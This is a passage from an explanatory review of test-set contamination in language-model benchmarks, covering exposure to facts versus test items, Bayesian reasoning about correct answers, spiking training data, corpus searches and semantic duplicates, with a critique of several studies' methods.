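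That comparison makes the method look better than it is. A question counted as solved if any pairing of the model's 36 layers produced the right answer, which gave the method 1,296 attempts, while the control changed one layer at a time and had only 36. Better evidence comes from a training method based on the same idea, which pulls the middle layer's representation towards a later one and needs no search at test time. It raised the same model's accuracy on chained questions from 9.6% to 18.7%. Misplaced facts therefore seem to be part of the problem, though the model still got more than four in five questions wrong.

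Asking Qwen2.5-7B to write out the two steps also raised its accuracy on the biomedical questions from 12% to 39%, perhaps because each step resembles a question it had trained on.

This limits what rote learning can do, but it doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' main result, because they tested new wordings of single facts, while Dai and colleagues tested new combinations of facts. When Wu and colleagues also tested combinations, the best accuracy was 36%, after the model had memorised the first relation for 20 passes. Accuracy was 14% at 0, 5, 10 and 15 passes, so the 36% may be partly due to chance.

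A model can fail a question even though its training data contained every fact needed to answer it. An evaluator who infers from a wrong answer that the facts were missing will often be mistaken.

### Looking for the fact in an open corpus

It is easy to know what was in the training data when the facts are about invented people. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) checked this for real questions using nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text, 97 million educational web documents, is public. They took 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and 10,570 from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. For each question, they used a keyword search to retrieve the 100 best-matching documents and looked for the answer's exact text. Another language model then judged whether the surrounding passage answered the question.

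That last step matters because a corpus can contain an answer's words without stating the fact. One question asks who won the previous year's women's college basketball championship, and the answer is South Carolina. The search found a passage about a team that had lost a game to South Carolina, but the passage doesn't mention the championship. By contrast, a sentence saying that nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972 does answer the question of when someone was last there.

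| | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Answer's text found | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| Passage supports the answer | 66.2% | 70.9% |
| Correct when supported (1.9-billion-parameter model) | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| Correct when not supported (same model) | 0.8% | 1.5% |

About one in ten text matches was a coincidence. An evaluator who searched only for "South Carolina" would have counted the model as exposed to a fact that the passage doesn't contain.

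In the bottom two rows, the model answered correctly at most one time in five with a supporting passage, and almost never without one. On supported Natural Questions, the best of the larger models reached 25%, while those with 561 million parameters stayed below 1%.

Gu and colleagues grouped the supported questions by how many documents answered them, from 1–5 to more than 50. In the models with about 2 billion parameters, accuracy more than doubled between the rarest and the most common group, but the smallest models showed no such rise.

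Repetition may be only part of the reason. A fact that appears in 50 documents usually appears in many wordings and contexts, and the biography experiments show that variety can matter even when a model has already memorised the text. *NanoKnow* doesn't separate the effects of repetition and variety. Questions about common facts may also be easier.

The study also didn't check whether the corpus contained the questions themselves. Some supporting documents could be quizzes or study guides that print the same question with its answer. So the results show that accuracy depends on the presence of the fact, but unlike the results for invented people, they can't show that the model answered without having seen the question.

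### Exposure to a fact and exposure to an item

"The model had seen the answer" can mean that the model was exposed to the fact or to the test item. A model is exposed to a fact when its training data includes text stating it, such as the sentence about the Moon, whatever that text was written for. It is exposed to an item when the data includes the test's own question and answer, or a version derived from them, as it would if it contained a downloaded copy of Natural Questions.

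A knowledge test is meant to detect whether a model has been exposed to facts, so removing every page about the last Moon walk from the training data would leave nothing to measure. Exposure to the test question and its answer is contamination, because the model can then give the right date from the memorised pair even if it couldn't have retrieved the fact from a history page. This happened with the models that scored 9.7% on held-out people, which could answer nearly every question about people in the training half.

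Seeing a fact in pretraining can still distort a test meant to measure something other than knowledge. SQuAD supplies a passage and asks the model to find the answer in it, so prior knowledge shouldn't be needed. Yet the 1.9-billion-parameter model gave exact answers to 67.2% of questions whose facts were in its pretraining text and 55.4% of the others. When a language model judged the answers and accepted other wordings, the gap shrank from 12 points to 5. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the other questions were harder. But prior knowledge can apparently raise a reading score slightly, even if no test questions leaked into the training data.

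Some texts are hard to classify. A web page may have printed a common Google question with its answer long before the question appeared in a benchmark. Keeping the benchmark secret would not have stopped a model from training on that page, so by the secrecy test described earlier, the page doesn't count as exposure to the benchmark item. But it has much the same effect on the model, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can retrieve the fact more generally would have to ask for it in another way.

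Exposure to some questions can also help a model answer others from facts it has already learned. After training on the biographies alone, Llama 3.2 answered 0.2% of Zhang and colleagues' questions correctly. Mixing in questions about half of the people raised accuracy to 98.4% on that half and 74.7% on the other. Much of the increase probably came from learning how to respond to such questions, which most released models can already do. But an evaluator who compared the two halves would find a gap of 24 points and could easily mistake it for the whole effect of exposure, even though the training questions also raised accuracy on the held-out half.

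## How much a correct answer says about exposure

Suppose a model answers the scarf question correctly. The chance that the question and its answer were in the training data depends on how likely exposure was to begin with, and on how much more often the model would be right with exposure than without it. Write E for exposure to the question together with its answer. The odds of E are the probability that it happened divided by the probability that it didn't, and Bayes' rule gives

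P(E | correct) / P(not E | correct) = [P(E) / P(not E)] × [P(correct | E) / P(correct | not E)]

Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of exposure at 20% (odds of 0.25) before seeing the answer, and the model gets 95% of exposed items right. If it would get 25% of them right without exposure, a correct answer multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.25, or 3.8, raising them to 0.95, a probability of about 49%. If it would get 90% right without exposure, a correct answer multiplies the odds by only 1.06, and the probability rises to 21%.

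| Correct without exposure | Odds multiplied by | Chance of exposure after a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 96% | 1% |
| 25% | 3.8 | 49% | 2% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 32% | 2% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 21% | 11% |

As models improve, a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of exposure. If a model had a 90% chance of answering a question correctly without having seen it, a correct answer would raise the probability of exposure from 20% to only about 22%, even if exposure guaranteed a correct answer.

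In the last column, wrong answers are strong evidence against exposure largely because of the assumed 95%. In Singh's experiment, models correctly answered at most 36% of the tasks they had trained on, compared with 25% for guessing. With those figures, a right answer raises the probability of exposure from 20% to 26%, and a wrong one lowers it to 18%.

A model's accuracy on a question without exposure to it is hard to estimate. The estimate has to be for that particular question, because a model that averages 50% may always get some questions right and others wrong. The model's benchmark score isn't a suitable estimate either, because exposure may already have raised it.

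### Problems with no answer to memorise

The first row of the table suggests that a correct answer to a very hard problem almost proves exposure, but this can hold only if someone had already solved the problem. If no answer existed, the prior odds of exposure to one were zero, and multiplying them by any number leaves them at zero.

One good example is the unit distance problem, in which Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives more than n raised to a power that shrinks towards 1 as n grows. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof that some arrangements reach n raised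 to a fixed power above 1. The power in the paper's worked example exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture.

The question was famous, so the model had very probably met it in training. Most of what it had seen about the answer favored the wrong one, since most experts seem to have believed the conjecture. But Alon and colleagues trace the main ingredients of its solution to earlier work in number theory, including methods for building endless sequences of ever larger number systems. Others had already used these methods in coding theory and sphere packing. The new step was to let the number system grow without limit where earlier constructions had kept it fixed.

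Exposure is a matter of degree. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a spectrum that the mathematician Terence Tao proposed. At one end, the whole solution is in the literature and the model reproduces it. Towards the other, the model recombines known techniques, as people do in much of their own research.

The argument also holds only if the problem is really open, and a problem labeled open may already have been solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes an AI-assisted screening of 700 conjectures marked "open" in Bloom's database of Erdős problems. The screening settled 13 of them, but the researchers found that eight of those already had solutions in the literature. Those eight were only about 1% of the 700 but more than half of the 13 settled, since problems that are easier to solve are more likely to have been solved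 before.

A search can reduce this doubt but not remove it. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) covers a problem solved in January by Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic. A forum member who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was credited with solving looked for one here and found none. According to the write-up, nobody can prove there isn't one. An overlooked solution is much less plausible for the unit distance problem, because so many mathematicians had published partial results on it.

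Adamczewski and Bloom turned the idea into a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none. Using open problems keeps out memorised answers, but the scores don't distinguish the four models that solved none. Another project, First Proof, uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so an answer exists but should not be in any training data. For seven of the ten problems in its second round, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade. Both kinds of problem are useful for only a limited time, because a published solution can enter the next model's training data.

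### Familiar questions in released models

Most test questions have published answers. Even so, *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that three models of about 7 billion parameters had 47.2% lower accuracy, on average, on the MMLU questions they had "memorised". If exposure usually made a model both familiar with a question and right about it, familiarity and accuracy should instead go together in released models.

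A question counted as memorised if the model, shown the question without its options, wrote out all the options word for word. The prompt named MMLU and included five example questions from the same subject. Between 6.5% and 7.0% of the questions met this definition, depending on the model.

A fault in the selection could explain the result. In one MMLU subject, moral scenarios, every question has the same four options, which combine "Wrong" and "Not wrong". A model can copy these from the examples without having seen the question before. Xu and colleagues recognised the problem and tried to remove questions whose options occurred more than once. But their filter left 14,006 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set. It removed only 36, so most of the 895 questions on moral scenarios must have remained. The memorised sets contain 909 to 982 questions, suspiciously close to 895, and small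 models of that generation tended to score near chance on moral scenarios. The lower accuracy probably comes largely from this one subject.

Their second analysis has a different problem. They placed questions on a five-by-five grid by degree of memorisation and by ability, and found that the two had correlations of −0.78 to −0.88 across the three models. But they calculated these using only two opposite corners of the grid, one with high memorisation and low ability and the other with the reverse. Even two unrelated quantities, spread evenly over the grid, would have a correlation of about −0.87 in those corners.

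Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, looked for a link between question familiarity and scores on a new benchmark. The benchmark covers statistics of the US population, such as the probability that a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana. To estimate whether a model had seen a question, they used question entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the question's text. They found no relation between entropy and score for LLaMA3 8B and Phi-4.

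This is weak evidence that accuracy does not depend on familiarity, because the researchers wrote the questions from templates for this benchmark and the models may have had little exposure to them. The appendix also reports only that entropy and scores were not positively correlated, whereas memorising questions with their answers should produce a negative correlation, with low entropy going with high scores. The models did best on data such as arrest and employment statistics, and Plečko and colleagues note that the detailed tables for three of the four datasets with the best scores are on public websites. Exposure to those facts could have helped the models without making the questions familiar.

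Better evidence comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete many truncated AIME 2024 problems that it then answered wrongly.

### Matched items kept out of training

The odds calculation requires an estimate of how well the model would have done without exposure. An evaluator can get one by testing the same model on similar items that were not in its training data. The difference between its scores on the original items and the similar ones then estimates the average effect of exposure.

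The two groups of items must be similar in a strict sense. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, proposes that someone who reads only the items should be unable to tell which group they came from. Random assignment meets this standard exactly, but only someone who controls the training can use it. Another way is to commission a matching set of new items. GSM1k, for example, consists of new school mathematics problems written to match GSM8K in how often people solve them, how many steps they take and how large the answers are. A third way is to use a portion that the developer held out from the same source, though this can fail if the source is in date order.

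Comparing items from before and after a model's training cutoff usually doesn't meet the requirement, because topics and styles change, and difficulty can too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score drops 65 points from MATH-500 to the newer LiveMathBench, but the newer problems may be harder, so the drop isn't a reliable measure of the effect of exposure.

Suppose a model scores 80% on an old benchmark and 70% on a well-matched new one, with 1,000 items in each. Chance alone would rarely move the gap by more than about four points, so exposure probably raised the old score by 6 to 14 points. Even if every old item was in the training data, exposure accounts for only about 10 of every 80 correct answers, assuming it never turned a right answer into a wrong one. The model would have answered the other 70 correctly anyway, though the comparison can't identify which ones they are.

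### Inserting test items on purpose

In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that developers insert a few test items into the training data at known rates and keep others out for comparison. Developers can then see how exposure affects their model's log-probabilities, and use this to judge the items whose history is unknown.

The fullest version of the method needs two estimates for each item. The first, pᵢ, is the probability that the model trained on it, based on how well the model predicts the item's tokens. The second, cᵢ, is the probability that the model would have been right without exposure, based on how another model does on the same item. With yᵢ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score is

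average of [pᵢ × cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × yᵢ]

If there is a 90% chance that the model saw an item in training, and a 30% chance that it would have solved the item without seeing it, a correct answer counts as 0.37 instead of 1. A correct answer to an item that was almost certainly not in training counts as nearly 1.

Wei and colleagues tested this on the Hubble models, which come in pairs that differ only in whether test items and other texts were inserted into the training data. The model trained without these insertions shows what the score would have been without exposure. Each simulated test had 500 MMLU items, 30% of which were exposed. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

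| Exposed items | Copies | No correction | Giving less weight to likely exposed items | Using both estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Chosen at random | 16 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Chosen at random | 64 or 256 | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones | 64 or 256 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard ones | 64 or 256 | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The correction works well when exposure is heavy and unrelated to difficulty. When the exposed items are easy, the model would have got them right anyway, and the correction makes the score much less accurate. When they are hard, the correction leaves about half of the error. A developer often won't know which case applies, and leaks may well include some kinds of question more often than others.

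When the training data contained only one copy of each exposed MMLU item, log-probabilities barely distinguished exposed items from clean ones, with AUROCs between 53% and 56%. A single copy also had little effect on the benchmark score, so this failure matters less for interpreting the score than for determining whether a model saw a particular item.

About ten inserted items were enough to calibrate the exposure estimate, and inserted Wikipedia passages often worked nearly as well as test items. The estimate of unaided accuracy needed several hundred items. But an outside evaluator can't insert items once a model has been trained, and Wei and colleagues tested only exact copies. Their exposure estimates also included the question's tokens, so the estimates could miss exposure in a model trained to predict the answer given the question.

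### Details that the question doesn't reveal

Another approach is to ask for something a model is very unlikely to produce without exposure. Guessing succeeded a quarter of the time on Singh's invented facts, but asking for longer text can reduce that rate to nearly zero.

Wrong options can help test whether a model has seen a question, because solving the question doesn't usually reveal how its author worded them. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) hid one wrong option in each of 513 MMLU questions, told six models which option was correct and asked them to restore the hidden one. On average, the models reproduced it word for word 14.2% of the time.

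Suppose a model restores a hidden answer option 30% of the time if it trained on the item and 1% of the time if it didn't. If the probability of exposure was 20% before the test, one success raises it to 88%, while one failure lowers it only to 15%. These rates are invented, but in demanding tests of recall, a success is usually much stronger evidence for exposure than a failure is against it.

The experiment doesn't measure how often a model would guess the missing option exactly without having seen the question. If three options are 2, 4 and 8, a model may well guess that the fourth is 16. Reddy M and Karmakar assume the chance of such an exact match is about zero, but they did not check this by running the test on new questions.

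Their headline figure, that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorisation, deserves little weight. It also counts questions where a model restored half of an option's words or filled in one missing word of the question, which a fluent model can often do from context. DeepSeek-R1 did not restore any option or missing word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%. The researchers attribute this to a distributed form of memory, but a problem with how they extracted or scored its answers seems at least as likely.

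Recalling a wrong option is evidence that the model trained on that item, possibly without the answer.

### Searching the training data

When the training data are public, an evaluator can search them directly for a test question. For *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an index that finds exact strings in 46 terabytes of web text and other training data. They split each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and flagged it if at least 80% of these appeared somewhere in a corpus. In DCLM-baseline, a large public training set, they flagged 27.7% of a sample of MMLU questions and 32.6% of ARC-Challenge questions.

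They searched for the question because answers are often too short to identify an item. They then had a language model check whether the matching documents also contained the answer.

| What the matching documents contained | DCLM-baseline | Web crawl from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Question with its answer as in the benchmark | 82.6% | 58% |
| Question with the answer in other words | 2.1% | 6.2% |
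| Question without the answer | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| An unrelated text | 1% | 3% |

In the newer crawl, almost a third of the flagged questions had no answer beside them. An evaluator who ran only the first search would have counted these as exposure to the whole item. For reading-comprehension tests, the search covered the passage, not the question. SQuAD's rate of 40.1% in DCLM-baseline therefore mostly reflects the presence of its Wikipedia passages on the web.

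Finding a question's exact text in a corpus shows that a particular model trained on it only if the model's developer used that corpus. The search also misses reworded versions, so a question with no match may still have appeared in the model's training data in another form.

### Duplicates in meaning

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates, which an exact search misses. They define a semantic duplicate as a training example that differs in wording from a test item but teaches a model enough to solve it. One example is a function for flattening nested lists that solves the same task as an item in MBPP, a set of short Python problems.

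One study searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the later training data of Olmo 3, an open model. It compared texts by numerical representations of their meaning, then had a language model judge the closest matches. Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the items from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. The exact search in the other study had flagged only 0.4% of MBPP items in DCLM-baseline. The two studies searched different data, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. The filters that developers normally use to remove test items caught few of the semantic duplicates, and the best single filter removed 6.5%.

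The 100% figure for MBPP may make the overlap seem more unusual than it is, because MBPP's problems are basic and any large collection of code will include functions that flatten lists. A person who learned to program from such examples would also have "seen" the test in this sense.

The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on either exact copies or semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark, with reasoning written by a stronger model. MuSR consists of reasoning problems set in stories.

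| Training | MuSR, half in training | MuSR, held-out half | MBPP, half in training | MBPP, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% | – | 46.4% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

Training the model on half of the MuSR items raised its score on the held-out half as much as on the half in training, by more than 20 points in each case. An evaluator who compared the two halves would have concluded that exposure had no effect. The matched-items method fails here because training on one half taught the model much of what it needed to answer the other.

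In a more realistic test, the researchers replaced 5% of a 10,000-example fine-tuning set with semantic duplicates of half of MuSR. After ten passes, three models scored about 10 to 11 points higher on the held-out half than they did when trained without the duplicates. Olmo 3 showed no gap after five passes, and part of its later gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse during training.

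### One item or the whole score

Suppose an evaluator knows that half of the MuSR benchmark was in a model's training data and wants to know whether one particular item was. The model answered 87.9% of the seen items correctly and 87.3% of the unseen ones. A correct answer is therefore almost no evidence that the item was seen, since it raises the probability only from 50% to 50.2%.

If the evaluator wants to know whether the benchmark score is inflated, the relevant comparison is with the 66.0% the model scored before training on any of the benchmark. The score has since risen by over 20 points, both on items the model saw in training and on items it never saw.

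That rise isn't inflation if the model became better at reasoning about stories in general. Spiesberger and colleagues checked this with another set of detective stories, where accuracy stayed at about 28%. But that is close to guessing, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another set of Python problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%. That looks more like a general gain in programming than recall of a benchmark.

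A score can also stay almost unchanged when a model has certainly been exposed to some of the questions. In the Hubble simulations, when 30% of the MMLU items each appeared once in the training data, the uncorrected score was within about two points of the clean one. An evaluator with access to the training data could prove that all 150 of those items had been exposed and still have little reason to distrust the score.
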